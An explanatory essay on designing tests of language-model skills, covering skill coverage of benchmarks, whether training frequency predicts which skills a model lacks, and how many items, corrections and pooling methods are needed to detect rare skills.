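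Even a strong correlation between two skills doesn't make them the same skill. Arda and colleagues estimate that 55 of their 3,811 models have mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, and that 52 of those have also mastered divisibility rules for factorials. But testing the divisibility rules can't replace testing dice rolls, because 115 of the 167 models that have mastered the rules haven't mastered dice rolls. Links like this one also differ between groups of models. When Arda and colleagues looked for them separately in five model families, any two families shared only 9% to 31% of the links found in either. Two skills may go together only because most developers train on both, and a developer who changes the training data can break the connection.

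Correlations are still useful for choosing a smaller set of benchmarks for comparing existing models. In Wang's analysis, seven of the twelve benchmarks preserve 90% of the variation. But measuring coverage this way can give a different result from measuring coverage of skills. MuSR was among the four most useful benchmarks in all 500 resamples, yet by Arda and colleagues' labels it is the most redundant of their five, since BBH alone covers 82% of MuSR's skills. The two results are compatible because a benchmark can test the same skills as others and still separate models differently. A tester who wants to drop a benchmark should therefore first decide whether the aim is to rank models or to cover skills.

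### A rare skill that no benchmark asks about

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a large pool of benchmarks covers Befunge-98 too little. The table compares a pool with a few Befunge items to one with none.

| Measure | A few Befunge items | No Befunge items |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled skills | Shows a low count, unless the labels merge Befunge with other programming | Shows a gap only if the list comes from outside the pool |
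| Concepts in a model | Shows low coverage if the dictionary has a Befunge concept | Shows zero coverage under the same condition |
| Activated neurons | Selects an item early if it activates unusual neurons | Shows nothing |
| Score correlations | Loses the items in a benchmark's average | Shows nothing |

Neuron coverage shows nothing in the last column because its 80% target is a share of the neurons that the full pool activates. A tester could compare these with all the neurons in the model, which might reveal that many had never been active, but not what they were for. Score correlations have a similar limitation. Wang's theory allows for hidden directions of ability, but a table of scores can't identify a direction that no benchmark measures.

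Concepts are more promising because a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a broad collection of text, not from the benchmarks. That is how the dictionary could include regulatory compliance when none of the ten benchmarks did. The dictionary is probably less useful for very rare skills. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a concept that the model doesn't represent, and a model that has hardly ever seen Befunge may not have a concept for it.

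That leaves lists that people compile for other purposes, such as school standards, job descriptions, software manuals and directories of programming languages. If a tester labels the pool's items against a directory that includes Befunge, the tester will see that the pool has no Befunge items, even if no model has ever seen the language.

Most entries in an outside list may be irrelevant to a given test. Bohacek and colleagues used a language model to judge which concepts mattered to each benchmark, and it accepted between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama dictionary, depending on the benchmark. Reporting every missing entry would make the important gaps hard to find, but a strict filter might remove them. Coverage is not very informative until someone decides what the test is for, and publishing the discarded entries at least lets others dispute what was removed.

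Even a partial measurement of coverage can improve a test with little effort. Critics may also object that no list of skills is ever complete, so a tester who insists on measuring coverage first will never start testing. But Bohacek and colleagues' method needs only slightly more computation than running the model on the benchmark, and a small language model can label thousands of items. Once the labels show which skills have too few items, a tester can write more. For skills missing from every available list, a tester has to rely on statistical estimates of how much remains unseen.

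## Does training frequency predict which skills a model lacks?

A coverage count may show that hundreds of skills have too few test items, and a tester can't write items for all of them at once. If models mostly lack skills that were rare in training, the tester can group skills into bands by training frequency and put most new items where accuracy starts to fall. If frequency is a poor guide, the tester would find more gaps by dividing new items equally or running a broad pilot.

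If a model learned 500 skills strictly in order of their frequency in training, a tester could find where its knowledge stops by testing nine of them, with enough items on each, instead of all 500. The tester would start with the middle skill, move to rarer skills if the model has it and to more common ones if it doesn't, and keep halving the remaining range.

### Learning skills whole and in order

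The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues predicts this kind of order. It assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies with which skills are needed follow a power law. Let the share of examples that need skill k be

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an example costs a loss of 1 if the model lacks the skill and 0 if it has it. A model with the n most frequent skills then has an average loss of

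L_n = Σ p_k (over all k > n) ≈ n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)),

where the approximation replaces the sum with an integral. Each skill arrives all at once, but the nth skill lowers the average by only p_n, which soon becomes tiny. The loss curve therefore looks smooth, and doubling the number of skills always multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−α).

Michaud and colleagues relate this to training data by assuming that a model learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples of it, τ. Of D training examples, D p_k involve skill k, so the last skill learned is skill n, where D p_n = τ. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss falls in proportion to D^(−α/(α+1)). Similarly, if every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large has room for twice as many skills.

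"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested whether training frequency predicts which skills a model lacks, using a task called multitask sparse parity. A small network receives 100 bits and has to say whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. There are 500 subtasks, each with its own three bits, and another 500 control bits indicate which subtask applies. The network has to learn which three bits matter for each subtask, and learning them for one doesn't reveal them for another. The subtasks' frequencies in the training data followed a power law with an exponent of α + 1 = 1.4.

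The average loss fell roughly as a power law with more data, more training or a wider network. The loss on a single subtask typically stayed flat for a while and then dropped. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, although the results were noisier for network size than for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting values partly influence which subtasks it learns.

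The table shows what two tests would record in an idealised version of this run, where the network learns subtasks in exact order of frequency and every subtask has the same threshold. A learned subtask scores 1 and an unlearned one scores 0, ignoring lucky guesses. The amount of data is given as a multiple of what the network needs to learn the first subtask.

| Training data | Subtasks learned | Equal-weight score | Frequency-weighted score |
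|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 34.5% |
| 25 | 10 | 2% | 73.5% |
| 240 | 50 | 10% | 89.2% |
| 630 | 100 | 20% | 93.5% |
| 2,300 | 250 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 6,000 | 500 | 100% | 100% |

Between the third row and the last, the frequency-weighted score rises by 11 points and the equal-weight score by 90. Neither average jumps when the network learns a new subtask, because even on the equal-weight test one subtask contributes only 0.2 points. The jumps appear only in separate results for each subtask.

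Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the timing of the jumps. In their simplified model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. While both numbers are small, each slows the growth of the other, and once they have grown a little, each speeds it up. Let r_k be the strength of skill k as a share of its full value, r_0 its starting value and f_k the skill's share of the training examples. After training time T,

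r_k = 1 / (1 + (1/r_0 − 1) exp(−c f_k T)),

where c depends on the learning rate and the scale of the answers. The strength reaches one half when

T = ln(1/r_0 − 1) / (c f_k),

so a skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long to learn. With an exponent of 1.6, as in one of their experiments, the second skill takes 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth takes 13 times as long. Nam and colleagues fitted a single number to a network's learning of one skill. Their formulas then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills, as training time, data or width increased.

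However, every subtask in both studies depends on three bits, so all of them are about equally hard, and frequency is almost the only thing that can determine the order in which models learn them. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens of natural text across the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. If their theory is right, predicting most tokens takes several skills.

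### Frequency times feature strength

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that take several *features* to solve. Features are patterns in the input that help with the answer. They simulated 32 tasks, each with its own features and frequency. The model had to compress every input into N numbers (its width), so it could keep only N features in total.

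Write π_k for the frequency of task k and λ_kj for the strength of its jth feature, meaning the amount by which learning that feature lowers the loss on the task. Since task k makes up a share π_k of the examples, learning the feature lowers the average loss by

u_kj = π_k λ_kj.

Huang and colleagues define a feature's *utility* as its task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. The features don't overlap, so keeping the N features with the highest utilities gives the lowest possible loss. In their main simulation, the strengths within a task fell as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If one task is ten times as frequent as another, its first three features have utilities of 10, 2.5 and 1.1, compared with 1 for the best feature of the rare task. The model therefore learns three features of the common task before any of the rare one.

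In the simulation, wider models kept the features of rarer tasks, as the theorem predicts. When each task had only one feature, a model of width N kept the N most frequent tasks almost exactly. The quantization model's order thus holds in the special case where tasks don't differ in complexity.

A task is complex, in this sense, if its signal is spread over many features. If two tasks have the same total strength, but one has a single feature and the other has ten equal ones, the formula implies that the complex task must be more than ten times as frequent for the model to learn any of it before the simple one. A model can therefore have a rare, simple skill but lack a common, complex one. This is the main problem with choosing test items by frequency alone, since a tester who used nearly all of them on rare skills would miss the common skill that the model lacks.

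Huang and colleagues also varied complexity directly. The number of features needed to capture 90% of a task's signal ranged from 4 to 7 in one set of simulations and from 2 to 12 in another. In the wider range, frequency no longer predicted the order of learning, because the model learned the third feature of the rarest task before some later features of more frequent tasks. Utilities still predicted the loss well. But the rarest task was always the most complex and the most frequent the simplest, so these simulations never compared a common, complex task with a rare, simple one, and conclusions about that case rest on the theorem.

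Training a narrow model for ten times as long didn't help. To see why, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplied all the missed examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned a little from each batch but lost it while training on the common tasks, whereas wide models kept enough to build on. A count of training examples doesn't capture this effect of spacing.

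Huang and colleagues then trained language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models use the design of OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. They inserted tasks into the text that were unlikely to appear elsewhere in it. For these tasks, they gave each of 100 arbitrary tokens a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model is given two of these tokens and has to predict a label that depends on whether the first number is smaller. In modular addition, it has to predict the token whose number is the sum of the two, with any hundreds dropped. They kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so memorising the training pairs wasn't enough.

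The insertion rate ranged from roughly a thousand examples per training batch to one every ten batches. The models learned the comparison task sooner when it was more frequent, and larger models learned it at rates where smaller ones failed. For modular addition, only the larger models at the higher rates learned to solve pairs they hadn't seen. Spacing also mattered for this task, since inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave a higher loss than inserting one in every batch.

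The paper's abstract describes these tasks as varying in complexity too, but according to a footnote, the complexity of a natural task is hard to define and this part of the paper studies only frequency. The choice of rates offers a hint about complexity. To compare what models of different sizes had learned internally, Huang and colleagues used modular addition at more than 3,000 times the rate of the comparison task. Addition probably needs far more examples, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

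Measurements inside the models support the interference explanation. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text often changed the neurons involved in the comparison task in directions that happened to align with the task or oppose it. The similarity between the directions of change from ordinary text and from the task averaged 0.10, where 1 means identical, with a standard deviation of 0.09. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was nearly zero and the standard deviation was 0.02.

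Because the frequency threshold depends on model size, testers can't simply apply one measured on a small model to a large one. Huang and colleagues didn't test any model near the size of today's leading ones, and they chose rates similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns anyway.

Other researchers explain the order in which models learn skills by how those skills depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that skills emerge in an order that is stable across models, with simple components before the skills that combine them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a similar finding from saved versions of language models, and an account in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Frequency could still play a role under these views, but they suggest that a tester who finds a missing component should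 also check the skills built on it, however common those skills are in the training data.

### Counting facts

Researchers know most about the effect of frequency on facts, which are easier to count than skills like debugging. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. Sun and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models on Head-to-Tail, their set of 18,000 questions, and found that accuracy fell as the entities became more obscure. The models in both studies are long out of date.

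In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the mentions of each entity. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, their models answered 7.4% of all questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in the text. OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on far more text, scored 13.9% and 74%. Frequency clearly matters a great deal for models of this size, but the models still answered about a quarter to a third of the questions in the frequent group incorrectly, so a test that excluded such questions would miss many gaps.

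Among the model sizes they tested, larger models improved mainly on pairs that appeared together often, whereas Huang and colleagues found that size helped with rare tasks. Perhaps models this small still had many of the frequent pairs left to learn. During training, the models also both learned and forgot more frequent facts, and they learned facts better when the text named an entity instead of using a phrase like "the team".

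*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on large models. It introduces ElephantBench, a test built from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. The researchers reasoned that developers were unlikely to have repeated such pages in training. Each of the 1,094 questions is about a fact on which sources disagree, and a complete answer gives every verified account. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another as August 27. The models had to answer from memory, without searching.

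| Model | Every account | At least one, but not all | None, or an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models almost always recalled something correct, so a tester who used these facts as a "tail" band and accepted any one verified answer would find hardly any gaps in those models. The same band would expose most of what Qwen3.5-2B lacks. But the facts may not be very rare. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative public sources, such as Wikipedia, supported each account, and a page that a filter discards can still be about someone as famous as Mother Teresa.

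Pan and colleagues also counted the documents supporting each account in their collection. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common account was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers. The same increase for the more common account was associated with a 10-point drop in outright failures and a 14-point rise in partial answers. The frequency of a specific claim therefore seems more informative than the frequency of its subject. Pan and colleagues stress that these are associations, since they don't know what the models trained on. A partial answer also doesn't prove that a model never learned the less common date, because the model may leave out a date it would classify as wrong.

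Gaps also occur among popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped LLaMA-3-8B's answers by the popularity of their subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were errors in which the model's internal response to the subject was weak. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were errors of that kind, and 14% were errors in which the internal response was about as strong as for correct answers. A tester who used only obscure subjects would rarely see this last kind of error.

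In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call rarity a "necessary but insufficient" condition for knowledge to belong to the long tail. They distinguish rare languages and dialects, cultures with little presence online, specialist fields, and facts that are very recent or poorly recorded. Models can fail in these areas for different reasons, so two skills that appear equally often in the training data aren't necessarily equally likely to be missing. For example, a tokenizer may split a word from a rare language into many tokens, while a recent event may be absent from the training data altogether.

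### Transfer and post-training

The strongest exception to frequency order occurs when common skills help with rare ones, as in *The Power of Power Law*. Similarly, in White and Arase's grammar test, rarer words barely lowered average accuracy, presumably because the grammatical rules themselves are common. Grouping those test items by word frequency would sort them by something that mattered little to the skill. GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly in esoteric languages once it could run programs, which shows that a model may also use a common skill to work around a rare one.

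Training frequency can also change after *pretraining*, the long first stage on general text. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, which can make a rare skill common. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task might be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. If a developer has added examples of a programming language during post-training, a count from the pretraining text will understate how often the language appeared in training. Developers also repeat favoured sources during pretraining, so a count from the raw text can be wrong even for that stage.

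Post-training can hide knowledge as well as add it. Badhe and colleagues report that it can lead models to hedge or decline obscure questions, because training penalizes wrong answers. On a test, these responses look like gaps in the model's knowledge of rare facts. Results also depend on how the model generates its answer. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of complete answers on ElephantBench by 14 points, with no change in training. Testers should therefore record refusals separately from wrong answers and try more than one way of asking before concluding that a model lacks a rare fact.

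### Popularity in place of training counts

When researchers can't count how often a named entity appears in a model's training data, they often use its Wikipedia page views instead. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested this substitute in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using the 7.4 trillion tokens of public training data for two OLMo models. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, including people, places and products, and kept the 200 least and 200 most frequent of each type. They then compared the ranking by page views with the ranking by training count.

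| Measure compared with training count | All entities kept | Least frequent 200 | Most frequent 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B's choices between pairs | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

These are rank correlations, averaged over the five types, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 0.76 depends on leaving out the entities in the middle. A measure that separated the two remaining groups perfectly but ordered entities at random within each would score 0.75. Page views therefore seem good at telling very common entities from very rare ones, but nearly useless for ranking the rare ones. For people and places in the rare group, the correlation was practically zero. Some of the weakness within groups is expected, because their members differ less from one another.

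The second row comes from asking the model which of two entities is more popular. This worked better than page views, though not well for rare entities. Because the method relies on the model's own responses, it could share the model's blind spots if the tester used it to choose items.

Other comparisons give mixed evidence on how well page views track training frequency. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.35 between page views and how often entities' names appeared in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models gave to entities' names. The second result supports using page views, but a name's probability is only a proxy for how often it appeared in training. The correlations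 may also differ because the papers chose different entities, an effect seen in Mozafari and colleagues' groups.

All of this concerns named entities. For procedures such as filling in a tax form or writing a Befunge program, testers can use proxies for training frequency, such as repository tags, but they have much less evidence about how well these proxies track training counts.

### Bands a tester can justify

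When the training data are public, a tester can justify several frequency bands, provided that the counts match the skill. For a fact, the relevant count is the number of passages where the subject and answer occur together, because the data may often mention a famous person's birthplace but never their shoe size. Simple text searches can miscount these passages. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that say "the Bills", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. In a comparison by Gottesman and colleagues, the precision of simple text searches fell as low as 27% when they retrieved many passages, while searches based on the researchers' labels stayed above 97%.

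Grouping counts into wide bands, each covering perhaps a tenfold range, makes such errors less harmful. The tester can also limit the count to data that a given version of the model had seen. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does this for entities such as countries at every saved checkpoint of OLMo-2-13B's training, adding together the counts for each entity's different names. If the post-training data are public, they belong in the count too, though not necessarily with the same weight.

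The tester should then divide each band by complexity, for example by the number of steps or component skills an item requires. Four frequency bands and three levels of complexity make twelve groups, with a separate group for common, complex skills. The number of steps is only a rough substitute for Huang and colleagues' measure, which nobody can yet calculate for a task like drafting a contract. A pilot can show whether accuracy falls as skills become rarer or more complex.

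When the training data are secret, the evidence supports dividing facts into little more than two bands, one for clearly popular entities and one for clearly obscure ones. The tester should label the bands by the proxy used, such as page views, not by training frequency. Within the obscure band, page views give no good reason to favour one entity over another, so it is better to give each an equal share of the test items. For other skills, a tester may have only a guess about what is rare, and should test that guess on a pilot before using it to allocate most of the items. If accuracy is no lower on the supposedly rare items than on the common ones, those bands aren't helping to find the gaps.

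## How many items does each design need to find a rare skill?

Suppose a tester suspects that a model lacks the rarest of the 1,000 skills in the running example. The test needs several items on that skill, because a model can guess an item right without the skill or slip up despite having it. How long the whole test must be to include enough of those items depends largely on how the tester draws items.

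### Reaching a skill at least once

If a tester draws n items independently, and each has probability q_i of testing skill i, the probability that none of them tests it is

(1 − q_i)^n.

Under equal random sampling, q_i is 1/1,000 for every skill, so 1,000 items miss any given skill with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Under frequency-weighted sampling with an exponent of 1, q_i for the rarest skill is 1/(1,000 × 7.4855), or about 1 in 7,500, so 1,000 items miss it with probability 87%. The sum of 1 − (1 − q_i)^n over all the skills is the expected number of skills that appear in a test of n items.

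| | Equal random sampling | Frequency-weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1,000 items miss the rarest skill | 37% | 87% |
| Skills that 1,000 items reach, on average | 632 | 334 |
| Items for a 95% chance of reaching the rarest skill | 3,000 | 22,400 |
| Items for an even chance of reaching all 1,000 skills | 7,300 | 40,000 |

Equal random sampling leaves out 368 skills because 264 others get two or more items by chance. Under frequency-weighted sampling, the most frequent skill alone takes about 134 of the 1,000 items, and each skill beyond about rank 193 is more likely to get no items than to get at least one.

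A tester with a list of skills can avoid this by writing one item for each, which covers all 1,000 skills with 1,000 items. Random sampling makes more sense when the tester has no list, or has a large pool of items that nobody has labelled by skill, such as a usage log.

### From one item to detection

Detecting a skill takes more than one item. Suppose the items are multiple-choice questions with four options. A model without the skill gets 25% right by guessing, and a model with it gets 60%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of crediting a skill that the model lacks, and wants at least an 80% chance of detecting one that it has. (This second probability is the test's *power*.) If the number of correct answers is approximately normally distributed, the tester needs

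n = (1.645 √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 √(0.60 × 0.40))² / (0.60 − 0.25)² ≈ 10.3,

which rounds up to 11 items. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to a 5% error rate and 80% power.

Exact binomial probabilities show that 11 items are slightly too few. To keep a guessing model's chance of passing below 5%, the tester has to set the pass mark at six, which a model with the skill reaches only 75% of the time. The smallest number that works is 14, with a pass mark of seven. A guessing model then passes 3.8% of the time and a model with the skill 85% of the time. Fifteen items don't work, because the pass mark has to rise to eight, and a model with the skill then passes only 79% of the time.

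The normal approximation causes worse problems when testers use it for error bars. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model answers three out of three items correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 44% to 100%. They note that some of the 23 categories in FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard mathematics problems, had fewer than three problems. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time in their simulations.

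For the rarest skill to get 11 items on average, the whole test needs about 11,000 items under equal random sampling and about 82,000 under frequency-weighted sampling. But with 11,000 items sampled equally, the rarest skill has only a 54% chance of getting at least 11. The exact calculation requires 14, and a 95% chance of getting that many takes about 20,700 items under equal sampling or 155,000 under frequency-weighted sampling.

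A tester who writes 14 items for each of the 1,000 skills needs 14,000 items. A frequency-weighted test of the same length has an average of 14 or more items for only the 133 most frequent skills. A tester who cares only about the rarest skill needs 14 items, all on that skill.

The figure of 14 depends on how far apart the two accuracies are. If a model with the skill gets only 40% right, the normal approximation gives 57 items. With open questions, which a model without the skill gets right perhaps 5% of the time, four items are enough, with a pass mark of two. So replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones can reduce the number of items needed more than changing how the test spreads them over skills. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Fourteen questions about one passage provide less evidence than 14 questions about different passages, because a model that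 misreads the passage may get them all wrong.

### False detections across 1,000 skills

Even a 5% error rate per skill produces many mistakes over a long list. Suppose a model has the 100 most frequent skills, with 60% accuracy on each, and guesses on the other 900. With 14 items per skill, the tester can expect to detect 85 of the 100 and to credit the model with another 34 that it lacks. Nearly three in ten of the reported skills would be false, and all of the false ones would be among the 900 rarer skills, where the tester was looking for gaps.

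The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 skills then gets an error rate of 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false detection to at most 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of detections that are false. For each skill, the tester calculates a p-value, which is the probability that a guessing model would do at least as well. The tester then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k × 0.05/1,000, and credits the model with the first k skills.

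| Method | Items per skill | Pass mark | True detections, out of 100 | False detections, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14 | 7 | 85 | 34 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 25 | 13 | 85 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 42 | 23 | 80 | 0.03 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg pass mark depends on the results, but in this example it would usually be 13. For most purposes this procedure seems the better choice, since it removes nine-tenths of the false detections and needs 17,000 fewer items than Bonferroni. However, it doesn't identify which detections are false, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes about its own results, where 77 of 166 tests passed. Someone who will rely on one particular skill may therefore prefer the stricter Bonferroni correction.

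Holm's method, a common refinement of Bonferroni, raises the permitted error rate after each detection. It makes little difference here, because 80 detections raise the rate only from 0.0050% to 0.0054%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports average power of 21.9% with Holm, 21.0% with Bonferroni and 26.0% with Benjamini–Hochberg in simulations with right-or-wrong scores.

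The number of items needed to correct for multiple tests grows slowly with the number of skills tested. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons between models requires about 2.1 times as many items. For the 1,000 skills here, the factor is three. A tester who names one skill in advance and tests only that one needs no correction.

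Missed detections cause a similar problem. Suppose another model has 900 of the skills and lacks 100. With 14 items per skill and no correction, the tester correctly marks about 96 of the 100 missing skills as undetected but also misses about 135 skills that the model has, so most of the apparent gaps are false. A tester who wants a reliable list of gaps should retest the undetected skills with new items, or require evidence that accuracy is below 60% before calling a skill missing.

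### Pooling skills into bands

Pooling skills reduces the number of items needed. If the tester divides the 1,000 skills into ten bands of 100 and draws 14 items at random from each band, the test has 140 items instead of 14,000. If the model's average accuracy in a band is around 60%, the test can detect that it is above guessing.

The saving shrinks when a model has only a few of the skills in a band. If it has ten of the 100 least frequent skills, its average accuracy on the band is 28.5%, and the tester needs about 970 items to distinguish that from 25%. Testing the 100 skills separately would take 1,400 items without a correction, but would also give some idea of which ten the model has. Detecting a single missing skill by pooling would take about 121,000 items, because a model with 99 of the 100 skills has an average accuracy of 59.65% instead of 60%.

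There are intermediate methods, which estimate each skill separately but move the estimate towards the band's average when the skill has few items. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a model of this kind from survey statistics. In its simplest form, the estimate for a skill is

γ × (accuracy on the skill's own items) + (1 − γ) × (average accuracy in the band),

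with γ = σ²/(σ² + d). Here σ² is the variance of true accuracy between skills in the band, and d is the variance due to the limited number of items on this skill. More items make d smaller, so the skill's own results count for more.

Kawano and colleagues also let the method use predictions, such as another model's grades or how often earlier models passed each item. They tested it on a benchmark and on human-graded work from deployed AI agents, and in both cases it gave more accurate estimates than using each group's results alone. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also recommends partial pooling, particularly when some groups have many more items than others.

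Partial pooling usually makes the estimates more accurate, but it can hide an isolated gap. Suppose the average accuracy in a band is 90%, true accuracies vary by about 10 points around it, and the model gets all four items on one skill wrong. With d estimated from the band's average, γ is 0.31 and the estimate for that skill is 62%. The method attributes the four failures mostly to chance because the model did well on the other skills in the band. Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken assumptions about how groups resemble one another do the most harm in the groups with the fewest results. A tester looking for gaps should publish the raw counts next to the smoothed estimates and write more items for any skill where the two differ a lot.

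### One sample for two averages

A tester can also reweight the results of an equal-weight test to estimate the frequency-weighted score. If the tester drew items with shares q_i and wants shares p_i, each result on skill i gets the weight p_i/q_i. To do this, the tester has to know how the items were chosen. In a simulation with graded conversations, Kawano and colleagues sampled user-rejected responses at about twice the rate of other responses, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew.

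Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. If results vary by about the same amount on every skill, the *effective sample size* is

n_eff = n / Σ (p_i²/q_i).

When equally sampled results are reweighted by skill frequency, the sum is 1,000 Σ p_i², the factor of 29 from the earlier comparison of training examples per test item. A test of 1,000 equally sampled items is then only as precise as 34 items sampled by frequency. When frequency-sampled results are reweighted equally, the sum is about 3.7, so 1,000 items are as precise as about 267 sampled equally. Reweighting by frequency loses more precision because the equal sample has on average only one item on the most frequent skill, which makes up 13% of the frequency-weighted score. With equal reweighting, no result counts for more than about 7.5 times the average.

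These factors are only a guide, since accuracy may be related to frequency. Suppose a model has fully mastered the 100 most frequent skills and none of the others. Reweighting an equal sample to match frequency then multiplies the number of items needed for the same precision by about 13 instead of 29, if the tester divides by the sum of the weights. Reweighting a frequency-based sample to equal weights gives a slightly more precise result than an equal random sample of the same size, because it has more items on the 100 skills where this model's results are furthest from its average of 10%.

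A mixture of the two designs works well for a tester who wants both averages. With 500 items from equal sampling and 500 from frequency-weighted sampling, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 700 for either average. The mixture seems a better default than either design alone when the tester doesn't know which average readers will want.

None of this helps detect an individual skill, since even the mixture gives the rarest skill only 0.57 items on average. Neyman allocation has the same limitation.

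### Tasks that combine skills

A test can cover more skills with the same number of items if each item requires several skills at once, as many tasks do. If each of 1,000 items requires four skills, chosen at random with equal probability from a list of 1,000, the test misses a given skill 1.8% of the time, compared with 37% when each item requires one. But if a model can fail at a combination of skills even when it has each one separately, the test must cover combinations too. A list of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. An item that requires four skills covers six pairs, so a test needs at least 83,250 items to cover every pair.

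An uneven distribution makes rare combinations much rarer than rare skills. In Wang and colleagues' permutation task, each item combines four of 120 permutations. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.5, the rarest fifth of the permutations makes up only 0.88% of those drawn, so an item made entirely of them appears about once in 170 million items. Under equal sampling, an item made entirely of permutations from the same fifth appears once in 625 (5⁴) items.

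*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) sampled combinations of skills at random because there were too many to test them all. It used 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each item, the researchers gave a model k skills and a topic and asked for a short text that showed all the skills. GPT-4 graded the texts, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades. They used 100 combinations for each k and counted the best of three attempts.

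GPT-4, the strongest model tested, earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 68% of three, 52% of four, 36% of five and 29% of six. If each skill had succeeded or failed independently, 94% for two would imply about 83% for six. The skills therefore interfered with one another, or fitting so many into a short text was itself hard. Either way, GPT-4's results on pairs poorly predicted its results on larger sets.

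One hundred items were enough because Yu and colleagues wanted the average over all combinations. There are about 127 billion combinations of six skills and a topic, but the standard error of the 29% is only about 4.5 points. When they used only 30 combinations for each number of skills, with Llama-2-70B as the grader, GPT-4's score rose from 57% with four skills to 63% with five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

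The averages contain little information about any particular skill. With 100 random pairs, about 14 of the 101 skills never come up, and a typical skill comes up twice. Yu and colleagues also calculated results for only the combinations without any of the 17 skills that were most common in a public collection of training text. Under their stricter grading, the share of GPT-4's texts that earned full marks fell from 19% to 8% with six skills, but rose slightly with two, three and four. If they kept the original combinations and dropped those with a common skill, as their description suggests, about 32 of the 100 six-skill combinations remained. The 8% would then represent two or three texts, which is weak evidence that rare skills are harder to combine.

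How skills fit together can also matter. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. They sorted solutions into patterns, such as A + B + C + D or A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), and counted equivalent expressions as the same pattern. There are 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four.

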